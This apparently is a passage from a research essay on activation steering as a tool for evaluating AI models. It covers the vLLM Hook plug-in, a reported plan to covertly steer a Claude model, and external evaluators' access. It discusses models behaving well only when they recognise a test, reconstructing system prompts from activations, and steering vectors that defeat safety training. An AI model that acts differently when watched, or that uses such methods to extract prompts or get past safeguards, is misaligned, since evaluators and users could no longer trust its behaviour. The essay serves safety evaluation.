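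A more basic difficulty with any output-level method is finding the right offset. A user who wants polite answers can learn an offset from polite examples, but a developer who wants to know what a model would do if it didn't recognise a test has no such examples, because the experiment is meant to discover that behaviour. Steering has an advantage here because it changes the suspected cause and lets the model produce the behaviour. But this depends on the steering direction representing test recognition and little else, which the control results for Mythos 5 put in doubt.

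### Access to activations without the weights

The person steering doesn't need a copy of the model for any of these experiments. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models on servers. Standard vLLM offers no way to read or change activations while it answers requests. The plug-in, which IBM researchers maintain, can record activations from chosen layers or add a steering vector to them. Each request can specify its own vector, strength and layers.

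Ko and colleagues say that the version they released on 4 November slows generation only a little. It builds the extra operations into the optimised routines that the server already runs. This makes it practical for a company to sell steering on an open model without its customers having to rent or manage the hardware. The maker of a closed model could offer the same service with similar software.

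Anthropic has planned to steer a closed model in its own service. Willison (2026) quotes its description of safeguards for the first Claude Fable 5, which would make the model less effective at helping develop competing frontier models. The possible methods included steering vectors, prompt changes and small fine-tunes, and users would not be told. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. Users whose requests triggered the safeguard would instead see a switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

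Outside evaluators have a stronger claim to this kind of access than ordinary customers. In the September report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages external evaluators to test different versions of its models, for example with and without training to avoid harm. Its general description of this testing doesn't mention access to activations. Testing a version without safety training can show what a model is capable of, but not whether the released version behaves well only because it recognises a test.

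SipIt recovered complete prompts from activations, so a customer who could read activations might be able to reconstruct a system prompt or hidden reasoning. A provider could avoid most of that risk by letting customers steer the model without reading its activations. An evaluator could submit pairs of contrasting sentences, and the provider could compute the vector, apply it and return only the text. However, a steering vector can still defeat safety training that withstands a prefill, as it did with the hardened Llama model. A provider would therefore probably have to restrict steering to evaluators it trusts, or limit the directions and strengths that customers can use.
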